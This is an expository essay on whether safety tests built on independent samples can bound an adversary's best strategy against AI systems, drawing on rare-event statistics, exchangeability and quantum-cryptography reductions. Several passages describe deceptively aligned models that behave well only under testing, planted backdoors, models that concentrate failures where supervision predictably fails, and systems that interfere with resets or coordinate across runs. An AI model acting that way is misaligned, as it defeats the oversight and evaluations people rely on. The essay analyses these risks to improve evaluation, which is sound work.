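# Whether tests on independent samples bound an adversary's best strategy against AI systems

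## The claim, the test and the adversary

Developers usually test the safety of an AI system by sampling. They draw prompts (the texts that a user might send) from some source, run the system on each, score the answers and publish the share of failures. But readers often want to know how badly the system could behave if somebody were trying to make it fail. Whether a sample can support a claim about deliberate attack is a question partly of statistics and partly of cryptography, where researchers have answered yes to a related question.

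If a language model correctly handles 1,000 safety prompts, each drawn independently from the same large pool, a statistician can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate on that pool is below about 0.3%. This bound applies to prompts drawn from the pool. A manager who concludes from it that no attacker will succeed more than 0.3% of the time is making a different claim, about what people will do.

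### Averages and maxima

A round is one use of the system, in which it takes an input and produces an output that a scorer marks as a failure or not. The inputs in the 1,000 rounds above are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning the testers drew each from the same fixed distribution and no draw influenced another. Much of learning theory assumes i.i.d. data, as the Alignment Forum's page *distributional shifts* explains, but the data a model receives in real life tend to come from a somewhat different distribution.

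Cases are exchangeable if reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. All i.i.d. cases are exchangeable, but exchangeable cases need not be independent. Suppose the operator tosses a coin to choose between a careful and a careless version of the model, then runs all 1,000 rounds on that version. The rounds are exchangeable, but a failure in round 1 makes a failure in round 2 more likely, because it is evidence that the careless version is running.

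Now write $D$ for the distribution of test prompts, $f(x)$ for the probability that the model fails on input $x$, and $S$ for the set of strategies open to the adversary. The statistician's claim and the manager's claim are

$$\sum_x D(x)\,f(x) \le 0.003 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max_{s \in S}\ \Pr[\text{failure} \mid s] \le 0.003 .$$

An average-case claim concerns the mean failure rate over a distribution of prompts, while a worst-case bound limits failure for every strategy the adversary could use. The average can be low even when an adversary can succeed every time. Consider a pool of one million equally likely prompts, where the model always fails on 1,000 of them and never on the others. A statistician who reports an average failure rate of 0.1% is correct, and a test of 1,000 random prompts has about a 37% chance of including none of the failing ones. But an attacker who has found one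 failing prompt can reuse it and succeed on every attempt.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) points out that even an average observed harm rate depends jointly on the model, the procedure for eliciting harm, the scoring rule, the threat model and the sampling protocol. The measured rate can therefore change, sometimes greatly, while the model stays the same. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested guard models, which sort prompts into harmful and harmless, on 1,300 prompts from public benchmarks and 145 new ones written for the study. Qwen3Guard-8B's accuracy fell from 91% on the public prompts to 34% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost only 6.3 points, so the large drop does not occur in every guard model, and 145 prompts is a small sample. The suspected cause of the drop is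 overfitting to the public benchmarks, or training data that overlapped with them.

A statistical guarantee also applies only to the source of its samples. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) computes error certificates for models that judge whether conversations are safe. When the system that generates the conversations changes, the framework's remedy is to label new samples and recompute the certificate.

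### Three adversaries

"Adversary" has at least three meanings here, and a clean test on independent samples has different implications for each.

One is the input-choosing attacker, who picks inputs to make the deployed system fail. This attacker does not need much skill. If every attempt had an independent 0.3% chance of success, 1,000 attempts would produce at least one success about 95% of the time. So the manager's sentence is wrong for anyone who can keep trying, unless "0.3%" means per attempt. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers do work this way, sampling a model in parallel until a harmful answer appears. The paper's estimator uses 100 samples to predict the attack success rate after 1,000 tries, with a mean absolute error of 1.66, against 12.04 for the baseline method.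 The paper also reports that some models that look robust in a standard test deteriorate quickly under repeated attempts. These results are useful but limited, because they cover an attacker who repeats attempts rather than one who searches for the worst input. Assessing the risk from an attacker who searches requires checking whether anyone has bounded the failure probability on the worst input, and on what assumptions about the model.

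The adversary may also be the system itself, or whoever built or controls it, when behaviour in one round depends on what happens in other rounds. The inputs may be ordinary. Suppose that a system fails in 0.3% of rounds, that it runs for 1,000 rounds, and that real damage takes ten failures in the same run. The expected number of failures is three. If failures are independent, a run has about a 0.1% chance of ten or more. If the system can bunch them, it can produce exactly ten failures in 30% of runs and none in the others, with the same average. Three checks concern this correlated behaviour: whether the tested and untested rounds are interchangeable, whether a bound for independent behaviour extends to correlated behaviour, and how much the extension weakens the bound.

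A system may also behave differently once testing ends. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, discusses an extreme version called deceptive alignment in *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, a list of research problems. A deceptively aligned model can tell training from later use and complies selectively, which, according to UK AISI, makes evaluation unreliable. A model can also behave differently without any such plan of its own if somebody has planted a backdoor, a modification that changes its behaviour on one trigger input. *Computational Complexity Theory*, from The Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research, raises the possibility that nobody can detect a backdoor before the trigger appears.

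It is less clear how much to worry about this. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) proves limits on what testers can learn from outside when behaviour depends on a hidden context, but it does so for worst-case model classes and states that typical trained models may not behave this way. Testers can also try to make the test look like real use. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly and colleagues (2026) built a test environment whose transcripts none of the models they tested could reliably tell from real deployment data. They still list evaluation awareness as a limitation, and their result does not carry over to later models. The relevant check is whether the system has memory or can change after the test, and more samples of the same kind do not help answer that.

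### Why cryptography raised hopes

In quantum key distribution, two parties use quantum signals over many rounds to create a shared secret key. An eavesdropper can treat every round independently and identically, which cryptographers call a collective attack, or act on all rounds jointly, which they call a general (or coherent) attack. General attacks are so varied that analysing them directly is tedious or impossible. For protocols that treat all rounds alike, however, the postselection theorem extends a bound against collective attacks to general ones, though the resulting bound is weaker.

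The main difference from AI testing lies in where that argument starts. A collective attack repeats the best single-round attack, which the security proof finds by maximising over all of them. A benchmark measures one fixed distribution of inputs. If $r(a)$ is the adversary's chance of success in one round with attack $a$, the cryptographer begins with a bound on

$$\max_a\, r(a),$$

whereas the tester has an estimate of $r(a_D)$, where $a_D$ is the particular "attack" of drawing a prompt at random from the test pool. It is usually a feeble one. "Independent" in cryptography restricts how the adversary may link the rounds and leaves the adversary free to do its worst within each round.

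Arnon-Friedman (2018), in *Reductions to IID in Device-independent Quantum Information Processing*, considers cooperating players who answer a referee's questions without communicating. Suppose their best possible chance of winning one game is $1-\alpha$. If they play $n$ games independently, using the best single-game strategy each time, their chance of winning more than a share $1-\alpha+\beta$ of the games shrinks exponentially in $n\beta^2$. Players who receive all the questions at once can do better by coordinating their answers across games, and the technical work is to show that this advantage is limited. Throughout, $1-\alpha$ is the best that any players can do in a single game. If someone had instead watched a few players guess at random and win 10% of their games, no theorem about repetition would make 10% a limit on good players.

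The hope was still reasonable, because the setting closely resembles AI testing. Arnon-Friedman's thesis studies the "device-independent" case, in which users hold a box that they cannot open and that an enemy may have built. They feed it inputs, record its outputs and decide from that record alone whether to trust it. The thesis shows that even in this case one can sometimes analyse a box that behaves independently in every round, then extend the result to boxes that do not. This takes one theorem for parallel boxes, which receive all inputs before answering and may let each answer depend on every round, and another for sequential boxes, which may let each answer depend on earlier rounds.

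The thesis also contains two warnings about borrowing the method. The first is that solving a problem for independent behaviour does not automatically solve the general case, because whether the reduction applies depends on its exact statement and on the details of the independent analysis. The second is that testers of a language model lack the games that users of a quantum box can run, based on what physicists call Bell inequalities. These games have winning rates that no classical device can reach, so a high score certifies something about the inside of the box. Arnon-Friedman notes that such guarantees are impossible with classical devices alone, because the adversary can program the box in advance to output a key of her choice.

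Even if the extension carried over to AI systems without loss, it would address only correlated behaviour. The prompts would still come from $D$, so the extension would place no new limits on an attacker who chooses the inputs.

### How alignment researchers have put the problem

*UK AISI's Alignment Team: Research Agenda* (2025) states the problem most clearly. The team hopes to prove that certain training methods, given enough resources, produce honest systems. If the remaining open problems are solved, learning theory would typically give a success rate of $1-\varepsilon$ for some small $\varepsilon$. Standard theory treats the remaining failures as randomly distributed, like the data. The team writes that, in the worst case for safety, a sufficiently advanced model "could strategically control the failures".

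A system that answers a million queries a day and fails on 0.3% of them fails 3,000 times a day. If the failures follow the distribution of the data, most of them occur on unremarkable queries. But a model that selects which queries to fail on can, at the same failure rate, place all 3,000 where a failure does most harm and nobody is looking. UK AISI's *Probabilistic Methods* treats the same worry as a measurement problem, because a system trying to escape supervision may misbehave only in the very rare cases where supervision will predictably fail, and ordinary small benchmarks cannot directly measure events that rare.

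One response is to accept that an adversary can choose where failures occur, and to limit the harm they can do. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) outline an argument for deploying an AI research agent inside a company. Training by debate, in which AI systems argue against each other and a judge decides, is supposed to keep the error rate below $\varepsilon$. They assume that every error is as harmful as possible, and argue that sabotage would take some number $Z$ of bad actions, more than the agent can commit in one run. The agent works in an offline datacentre for perhaps 12 hours and sends out a research paper, after which the developers reset everything.

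This argument is better for dropping the convenient assumption about where errors fall, but it is also narrow. Its calculation rests on the expected number of bad actions, which still allows them to bunch as described earlier. The runs must also stay isolated, and Buhl and colleagues admit that a system might interfere with the reset, or that separate runs might coordinate without communicating because they share the same underlying model. The argument fails by definition where a single action can do unacceptable damage. Buhl and colleagues suggest that the errors left after such training may tend to be inconsequential, but they say they are far from confident of this.

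In its agenda on *Learning Theory*, UK AISI lists as an open question whether there are ways to restrict what a system can do in the remaining $\varepsilon$ of cases. It also warns that average-case arguments do not give high assurance when an attacker can force the model into rare unsafe states.

### Questions to ask of a test report

None of this makes tests worthless. Kaur argues against that conclusion and names three conditions for carrying a result over from the test to real use: the sample must be large enough, the test inputs must represent the inputs in use, and a pass must reflect a property of the system rather than practice at passing. A claim about an adversary needs more than these. Someone holding a test report can ask, in this order:

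1. How many rounds did the testers run, how did they draw and score them, and what failure rate does the result rule out?
2. Did chance alone decide which cases went into the test, so that tested and untested cases are interchangeable?
3. If behaviour may be correlated across rounds, is there a proof that extends the independent bound to it?
4. Does the independent bound cover the best single-round attack, as in quantum key distribution, or only one distribution of inputs?
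5. How many possible inputs and outputs does one round have, and does the price of the extension leave a useful bound?
6. Can the system remember earlier rounds, or change after the test?
7. Who chooses the inputs once the system is in use?
8. If an attacker chooses them, which further assumptions connect the sampled inputs to the worst one, and has anybody checked those assumptions?

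## What a clean pass on independent samples establishes

Suppose a model fails on a share $p$ of the prompts in a test pool. Testers draw $n$ prompts from the pool independently and run the model once on each. The model passes one round with probability $1-p$, so it passes all of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

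$$(1-p_u)^n = 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad p_u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this limit for small medical trials in which no patient comes to harm. Its example is cisplatin, a cancer drug that causes irreversible hearing loss in up to 31% of patients. If every patient who takes it with a protective treatment keeps their hearing, the investigators need at least seven patients to say with 90% confidence that the treatment brings the rate below 31%.

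The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small, so $p_u \approx 3/n$. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. For 1,000 clean rounds, the exact limit is 0.299% and the rule gives 0.3%. For 20 clean rounds, the exact limit is 13.9% and the rule gives 15%.

This is an upper limit on the failure rate, not an estimate of it, and the model may never fail. The textbook interval (the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) is useless here because, with no observed failures, the rate and its standard error are both zero. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) repeats a warning from the medical literature that zero observed events do not show zero risk, and the advice to use exact binomial limits when events are rare.

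### How much testing a rare failure takes

A failure rate of 0.3% still allows 3,000 failures per million uses. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a developer needs about 3 million samples with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one. A model that fails at a rate of exactly one in a million still has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a million uses. For a 95% chance of no failures in a million uses, the rate has to be about 5 in 100 million, and a developer needs about 58 million samples with no failures to show that.

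Small tests provide some evidence about common failures. Kaur asks how much a clean record should shift the odds between two hypotheses, one with half the failure rate of the other. If the higher rate is 1%, 915 clean prompts shift the odds towards the safer hypothesis by a factor of 100. If it is 0.01%, the same shift takes 92,097 clean prompts. With 520 prompts and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, a clean record is 77% as likely under the worse hypothesis as under the better one, so it is very weak evidence. UK AISI lists estimating probabilities too small to sample as an open research problem.

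### Attackers who only resample

The limit does bound one kind of attacker. Someone who draws $N$ prompts from the test pool and keeps the worst result succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^N \le Np.$$

With $p = 0.3\%$ and $N = 1{,}000$, the attacker's chance of at least one success is the 95% worked out earlier. The simpler bound $Np$ gives 3, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1. For ten draws, $Np$ gives 3%, which is accurate. To bound the success probability of an attacker with $N$ draws at $\delta$, testers need roughly $3N/\delta$ clean samples. For 1,000 draws and a bound of 1%, they need about 300,000.

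Some attackers request many answers to one prompt. If they pick the prompt at random from the pool, their average success is still at most $1-(1-p)^N$, because $1-(1-f)^N$ is concave in $f$ and so its average over prompts can't exceed its value at the average failure rate. The bound no longer applies if they choose the prompt themselves.

The bound $Np$ holds even for correlated attempts, because the chance of at least one success never exceeds the sum of the separate chances. But it applies only to attackers who need a single success. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) study AI agents that must pass several milestones to complete a dangerous task. Testers start the agent from a prepared state at each milestone and record whether it gets through. Suppose the agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones, and the testers want 97.5%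 confidence that its chance of completing the task is at most 1%. The record meets that standard for up to 169 attempts in use if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but for only 10 if the agent keeps its progress.

Both figures depend on the untested assumption that, after every possible history, the agent's chance of passing a milestone stays at or below its chance in the test. Capping the average chance is not enough. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give the example of a hidden variable, set once per campaign, that with probability $r$ makes every attempt succeed and otherwise makes every attempt fail. If $r = 1\%$, the campaign passes two milestones in two tries with probability 1%, compared with 0.01% if the attempts were independent.

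### Attackers with a limited choice of inputs

Most attackers won't draw from the test pool. With $D$ (the test distribution) and $f$ (the failure probability) as before, let $Q(x)$ be the probability that the attacker sends input $x$. Suppose that no set of inputs is more than $\kappa$ times as likely under $Q$ as under $D$. Then $Q(x) \le \kappa D(x)$ for every single input, and

$$\sum_x Q(x)\,f(x) \;\le\; \kappa \sum_x D(x)\,f(x) \;=\; \kappa p.$$

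So a bound on the test pool transfers to the attacker at a price of $\kappa$.

An attacker who sends prompts from only one half of the pool, in the same proportions as before, makes each of those prompts twice as likely, so $\kappa = 2$. Each further halving doubles $\kappa$, so $\kappa = 2^k$ corresponds to $k$ bits of selection, or $k$ yes-or-no choices about which prompts to send. The logarithm of the largest density ratio is a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are, called the Rényi divergence of infinite order (*Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, 2012).

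Suppose an attacker sends only role-play prompts in French, which make up 1/64 of the pool, or six bits of selection. After 1,000 clean rounds, the limit on the attacker's success is 64 × 0.3%, or about 19% per attempt. The true figure would be that high only if nearly all of the model's failures were in French role-play. Testers who suspect this attack should sample those prompts directly, since 1,000 clean rounds on them would lower the limit to 0.3%. The transfer rule is more useful when testers don't know which prompts an attacker will favour but have some reason to think the attacker can't be very selective.

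Drawing $N$ inputs from $D$ and keeping the worst is a special case. An input $x$ can be the worst only if it is among the draws, which has probability at most $N D(x)$, so $\kappa = N$, and 1,000 draws amount to about ten bits. The same ratio appears in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), which studies systems that draw $n$ answers and keep the best.

The table gives the number of bits at which $\kappa p_u$ reaches 100% and the bound becomes empty.

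| Clean rounds | 95% upper limit | Failures per million uses at that limit | Bits of selection that empty the bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% | 29,500 | 5.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.299% | 2,990 | 8.4 |
| 100,000 | 0.0030% | 30 | 15.0 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 | 19.9 |

Each extra bit requires a test twice as large.

*Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (Haghtalab, Roughgarden and Shetty, 2021) considers an attacker who picks a new input distribution in each round after seeing all earlier rounds, but whose density must stay below $\kappa = 1/\sigma$ times the uniform density. The paper proves that, with high probability, all the inputs sent over $T$ rounds lie among roughly $\kappa T$ independent uniform draws, up to logarithmic factors. So against a fixed model, adapting gains this attacker little over someone who draws about $\kappa T$ independent uniform samples.

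The rule need not be linear. Blanchard, Shetty and Rakhlin (2026), in *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness*, require only that events with a tiny probability under a reference distribution also have a small probability under every distribution available to the adversary. (A cap on the average squared density ratio, the χ² form, is one such condition.) They show that this requirement is necessary and sufficient for a learner to cope with the adversary for every reasonably simple class of prediction rules. Without it, the adversary can place a fixed share of its probability in any of infinitely many separate regions, and can keep the learner guessing by a kind of binary search. Their theorem concerns learning from a stream of data, so it doesn't settle what a test of a finished model can show.

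An attacker facing a finished model can choose one input $x^*$ and send it every time, so $Q(x^*) = 1$ and $\kappa$ is at least $1/D(x^*)$. In a pool of a million equally likely prompts, $1/D(x^*)$ is a million, or about 20 bits. Getting $\kappa p$ down to 1% would then take about 300 million clean random draws, and going through the pool prompt by prompt would take far fewer tests. With free text, testers can't go through every possible prompt, and the attacker can write one they had no chance of drawing, so $D(x^*) = 0$ and no finite $\kappa$ exists.

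Kaur points out that in ordinary deployment, all the failures could lie among inputs that are very rare in the test but make up nearly all of real use. A clean test therefore places no upper limit on failures in use without an assumption linking the two distributions. A value for $\kappa$ is one such assumption, and it has to come from knowledge of the attacker. Kaur also compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts 3.1 to 3.5 times as similar to one another as to the queries. This is a reason for caution about small values of $\kappa$, but it doesn't estimate $\kappa$, because an average similarity isn't a density ratio and the queries came from ordinary users rather than attackers.

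### Where the arithmetic goes wrong in practice

Benchmark questions often come in groups of related items. This grouping doesn't undermine a claim about a fixed pool if testers draw from that pool at random, but it matters when the pool is meant to represent something wider, such as all prompts of a certain kind.

Lin, Frei and de la Peña (2026), in *Bounded Difference Concentration for Infinitely Exchangeable Sequences*, ran six open models on MMLU, a benchmark of 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and computed 95% intervals for each model's average subject score. Treating all questions as independent gave intervals of ±0.72 to ±0.83 percentage points. Letting questions in the same subject share a hidden success rate gave intervals four to seven times as wide, from ±3.29 to ±5.26 points.

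The intervals widen partly because scores vary a great deal between subjects. Gemma 2 9B got 39% in its worst subject and 95% in its best. In an exchangeable sequence that could continue indefinitely, the covariance between any two answers equals the variance of the hidden success rate they share, so it is never negative, and asking more questions on the same subjects doesn't average it away. A factor of about 1.4 in the widening comes from using a conservative tail bound for the wider intervals and a normal approximation for the narrower ones. Lin and colleagues say that one run of a benchmark can't prove their model of the dependence.

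The hidden variation cancels if the only aim is to predict the full benchmark score from a random subset of the questions. The score on a random 5,000 MMLU questions predicts the full score to within 1.54 points at 95% confidence. But readers of a safety report usually want a claim that extends beyond the benchmark, which requires the wider interval that includes the hidden variation.

A rough correction for a test without failures is to divide $n$ by $1+(m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of prompts per family and $\rho$ is the correlation within a family. If 1,000 prompts come from 40 templates with 25 variants each, and $\rho = 0.1$, they are equivalent to about 294 independent prompts, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 1%. If all variants of a template pass or fail together, only 40 independent trials remain and the limit is 7.2%. Kaur calls the substitution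 a first-order heuristic and prefers to model the dependence directly. Either way, $\rho$ can't be estimated from a test without failures, because measuring how failures cluster requires some failures.

Testers also have to decide what counts as one trial. An expert who sends a hundred probes, each based on the last answer, has run one trial. Kaur gives an example from the model card (the published documentation) for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports failures on four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five answers per prompt, but the card counts failing prompts rather than failing answers. Readers can put an interval of 0.33% to 3.09% on the share of prompts with a failure, but they can't calculate the failure rate per answer, which is what users experience.

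Reusing test prompts causes a different problem, because the formula assumes that nobody has adjusted the model in response to them. If developers patch each failure and rerun the same 1,000 prompts until all pass, the clean record shows only that the patches work on those prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B, the guard model that did much worse on new prompts, may have been adjusted in a similar way.

Fresh prompts help, but repeated attempts still require a statistical correction. Suppose a company tests 20 versions of a model, each with a true failure rate of 0.3%, on 1,000 fresh prompts each. Each version has a 5% chance of showing no failures, so the chance that at least one passes is 64%. To keep 95% confidence across all 20, the company can divide the 5% by 20, which doubles the upper limit that a clean pass puts on the failure rate, from 0.3% to about 0.6%. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, describes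 such corrections as well established, yet the usual practice is to publish a single accuracy figure per model. In a reanalysis of nine models ranked by MMLU score, 3 of the 8 gaps between neighbours were not statistically significant after correction.

Scorers make mistakes too. If a scorer misses a share $m$ of real failures, a clean record bounds only the failures that it can catch, and the limit on the true rate becomes

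$$p \le \frac{3}{n(1-m)}.$$

After 1,000 clean rounds, a scorer that misses half of all failures raises the upper limit on the failure rate to 0.6%, and one that misses nine in ten raises it to 3%. If the scorer always misses one kind of failure, the test sets no limit on how often that kind occurs. False alarms are less dangerous, but many testers check only the flagged answers by hand, which removes the false alarms and keeps the misses.

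Testers can estimate $m$ by giving the scorer known failures. If it catches 50 out of 50, its miss rate is below 5.8% with 95% confidence, provided those 50 resemble the failures the model would produce. Kaur recommends testing the whole procedure on a model known to have the harmful capability and publishing how often the procedure finds the harm. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report that rate.

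*Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) carefully reports a clean pass. An AI evaluation procedure produced no false signals on 20 components, and the paper reports this as an upper limit of 13.9% on the rate of false signals, below a tolerance of 20% chosen in advance. It explicitly says this does not show that the evaluator has no false positives, and it offers no guarantee for kinds of component outside the sample.

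A correct report of the test of 1,000 prompts would be: "We drew 1,000 prompts independently from pool D and ran this version of the model once on each. Our scorer flagged no failures. With 95% confidence, the rate at which it would flag failures on prompts drawn from D is below 0.3%." It would be incorrect to report that attackers will succeed against this model less than 0.3% of the time.

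## Making the tested and untested cases interchangeable

Suppose an operator has records of 10,000 conversations between a model and its users, and an expert has time to score 1,000 of them. The conversations aren't independent, because some users copied their prompts from the same website and others continued a conversation from the day before. The expert can still estimate an upper limit on the number of failures among the 9,000 conversations she doesn't read, if a random number generator picks the 1,000 she scores.

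Renner (2007), in *Symmetry implies independence*, describes the same problem in physics, where experimenters examine a few parts of a large system and draw conclusions about the rest. The unexamined parts might have nothing in common with the examined ones, so the experimenters have to assume something about the whole system. Renner shows that they need only assume symmetry, meaning that reordering the parts makes no difference.

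### Drawing from a finite pool

Probabilists usually write $n$ for the size of the pool and $k$ for the size of the sample, so a test of 1,000 rounds now has $k = 1{,}000$. Let $F$ be the number of failures in the pool. If the generator is equally likely to pick any set of $k$ cases, the chance that the sample contains no failures is

$$\frac{\binom{n-F}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

This is a special case of the hypergeometric distribution, which describes draws without replacement. In the example, a pool with 28 failures would give a clean sample 5.2% of the time, and a pool with 29 would do so 4.7% of the time. After 1,000 clean scores, the expert can say with 95% confidence that the pool contains at most 28 failures, or 0.31% of the conversations she didn't read. If she had scored 5,000 and found no failures, the limit would be four failures. When the sample is a tiny part of the pool, the limit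 is almost the same as for independent draws. For 1,000 clean scores from a pool of a million, it is about 0.3%.

The calculation requires that the selection be random and not depend on the results, and that each result be the same whether or not anyone scores it. Finished records automatically meet the second requirement. The failures can follow any pattern, because the only randomness in the calculation comes from the selection. If all 28 failures came from one user on one afternoon, the limit would be the same. The calculation therefore covers a system that bunches its failures, as long as the system can't predict which rounds the expert will read.

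Some scorers grade harm on a scale instead of recording a pass or a fail. For such scores, Serfling (1974), in *Probability Inequalities for the Sum in Sampling without Replacement*, proved a bound that depends on the share of the pool in the sample. If all scores lie between $a$ and $b$, with average $\mu$ over the pool and $\bar X_k$ over the sample, then

$$\Pr[\mu - \bar X_k \ge t] \;\le\; \exp\!\left(-\frac{2kt^2}{(b-a)^2\left(1-\frac{k-1}{n}\right)}\right).$$

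Serfling's inequality requires a random sample and known limits on the scores, but no information about how the scores are distributed. For 1,000 cases sampled from 10,000 and scored from 0 to 1, it gives a margin of 3.7 percentage points at 95% confidence, compared with 3.9 points for independent draws.

Serfling's inequality gives a loose bound when no tested case fails. It limits the failure rate in the pool to 3.7%, while the exact count limits it to 0.28%. The inequality has to hold even if half the cases fail, so its bound doesn't tighten when failures are rare. *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement* (Bardenet and Maillard, 2013) improves Serfling's result and adds a version that uses the variance of the scores, which is tighter when nearly all scores are the same.

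Testers may also want to give severe cases more weight. Lin and colleagues quote a theorem by Barber (2024) that covers this if the testers fix the weights in advance. If the weights $w_i$ add up to 1, the sample counts as $1/\sum w_i^2$ equally weighted cases. For example, if 100 of 1,000 cases carry half the total weight, the test counts as only 360 cases.

### A coin of unknown bias

Counting failures is enough for an audit of records, but a security argument often has to extend an analysis of independent rounds to rounds that are merely exchangeable. In the 1930s the mathematician Bruno de Finetti found a case in which this is possible. *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis, 2024) reviews his theorem and its later refinements.

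If someone draws a coin at random from a bag of coins with different biases and tosses it forever, the tosses are independent given the coin's bias. But an observer who doesn't know the bias learns something about it from each toss. If heads stands for a failure and tails for a pass, and every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the chance of a failure is 1/2 on the first toss, 1/3 after one pass and 1/1,002 after 1,000 passes.

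By de Finetti's theorem, every infinite exchangeable sequence of passes and failures has the same distribution as the tosses of such a coin, whether or not there is any coin behind it. If $x_i = 1$ for a failure and 0 for a pass, there is exactly one distribution $\mu$ of biases $p$ for which

$$\Pr[x_1,\dots,x_n] = \int_0^1 \prod_{i=1}^n p^{x_i}(1-p)^{1-x_i}\, d\mu(p) \qquad\text{for every } n.$$

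Behaviour of this kind is an i.i.d. mixture, meaning that one single-round behaviour is drawn at random and then repeated independently in every round. Later mathematicians extended the theorem to results that can take many values.

Vovk (2026), in *Exchangeability and randomness for infinite and finite sequences*, points out a result that would be very convenient for testers. If an event has probability at most $\alpha$ under every i.i.d. source, it also has probability at most $\alpha$ under every i.i.d. mixture, because a mixture is a weighted average of such sources. The same bound therefore holds for every infinite exchangeable sequence. But Vovk also recalls Andrei Kolmogorov's objection that nobody ever observes an infinite sequence.

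### An urn with two balls

De Finetti's theorem is false for finite sequences. Suppose an urn holds one red and one black ball, and both are drawn without replacement. The order is red-black or black-red, each with probability 1/2, so the two draws are exchangeable, but they never have the same colour.

If a coin comes up red with probability $p$, two tosses agree with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$, which is at least 1/2 for every $p$. Averaging over coins with different $p$ can't bring this below 1/2, so no i.i.d. mixture reproduces the urn, where two draws agree less than half the time.

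The two draws are negatively correlated, since a red ball on the first draw rules out red on the second. In an infinite exchangeable sequence the correlation can't be negative, because the only link between the cases is the hidden rate they share. When drawing without replacement from a pool of $n$, the correlation between any two draws is $-1/(n-1)$. This is −1 for the two balls but about −0.0001 for a pool of 10,000, which suggests that the failure matters less in large pools.

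A small sample from a large pool comes close to an i.i.d. mixture, but the whole pool may not. Vovk considers the numbers from 1 to $N$ in random order. This list never contains a repeat, but $N$ i.i.d. draws from these numbers avoid repeats with probability at most $N!/N^N$. For seven numbers this is 0.6%, and for 18 it is below two in ten million. So an event can be extremely rare under every i.i.d. source and certain under an exchangeable one. The gap is much smaller when each case has only two possible values.

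### How close a sample comes to independence

Diaconis and Freedman (1980), in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences*, worked out how good the approximation is. Let $P$ be the distribution of the first $k$ of $n$ exchangeable cases, and let $c$ be the number of values that one case can take (the alphabet size), which is 2 for a pass or fail. There is an i.i.d. mixture $M$ such that, for every event $A$ that depends on those $k$ cases,

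$$|P(A)-M(A)| \le \frac{ck}{n}.$$

For an alphabet of any size, including an infinite one, the corresponding bound is

$$|P(A)-M(A)| \le \frac{k(k-1)}{2n}.$$

The second bound has a short proof. Once we know what is in the pool, exchangeable cases are draws without replacement. If we put each case back before the next draw, the draws become independent. The two procedures differ only if the second one picks the same case twice. There are $k(k-1)/2$ pairs of draws, and each pair picks the same case with probability $1/n$.

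The constants in these bounds depend on how a source defines distance. Diaconis and Freedman give the bounds as $2ck/n$ and $k(k-1)/n$ because they define distance as twice the largest difference in probability. The blog post *deFinetti's Theorem Part II* gives the same definition in its summary of their paper. Gavalakis and colleagues also use the doubled distance, but they print the second bound as $k(k-1)/2n$. This must be a slip, since their own lower bound for an urn of $n$ different balls is higher than $k(k-1)/2n$ when $k$ is small.

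For 1,000 pass/fail results out of a million, the first bound gives an error of 0.2%. The second gives 50%, but it is the better bound when a case includes the full text of a prompt and its answer, because the number of possible texts is enormous. To get the error below 1% for 1,000 cases, the pool must contain 200,000 pass/fail results or about 50 million full texts.

### Why an added error is too coarse for rare events

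An error of 0.2% is small enough for many purposes, but it is far too large for a claim about a very rare event. Suppose a developer has proved that, if rounds are independent, a run of 1,000 rounds causes serious damage with probability at most one in a million. Whether damage occurs depends only on which rounds fail. The developer wants the same assurance for rounds that are exchangeable but not independent, and can treat the run as the start of an exchangeable sequence of a million. The bound becomes

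$$0.000001 + \frac{2 \times 1{,}000}{1{,}000{,}000} = 0.002001.$$

This bound is about 2,000 times weaker than the one for independent rounds, and nearly all of it comes from the error term. A better proof for independent rounds would hardly help, because the bound would still be 0.2% even if that proof showed a probability of zero. The developer would need an exchangeable sequence of 2 billion rounds to reduce the error term to one in a million, or about 500 billion rounds if the damage depended on their full text.

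Sharper estimates help only a little. Gavalakis and colleagues give a bound in terms of relative entropy, another measure of the difference between distributions. Converting it back into a difference of probabilities gives roughly $k\sqrt{c-1}/(2n)$, which is 0.05% in the example, still 500 times the target. Diaconis and Freedman gave examples showing that the rates at which their two errors shrink, $k/n$ and $k(k-1)/n$, can't be improved in general.

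The problem is that the error term is as large for rare events as for common ones. If the error multiplied the probability instead of adding to it, a sufficiently rare event would stay rare. Cryptographers use a reduction with this kind of multiplicative error.

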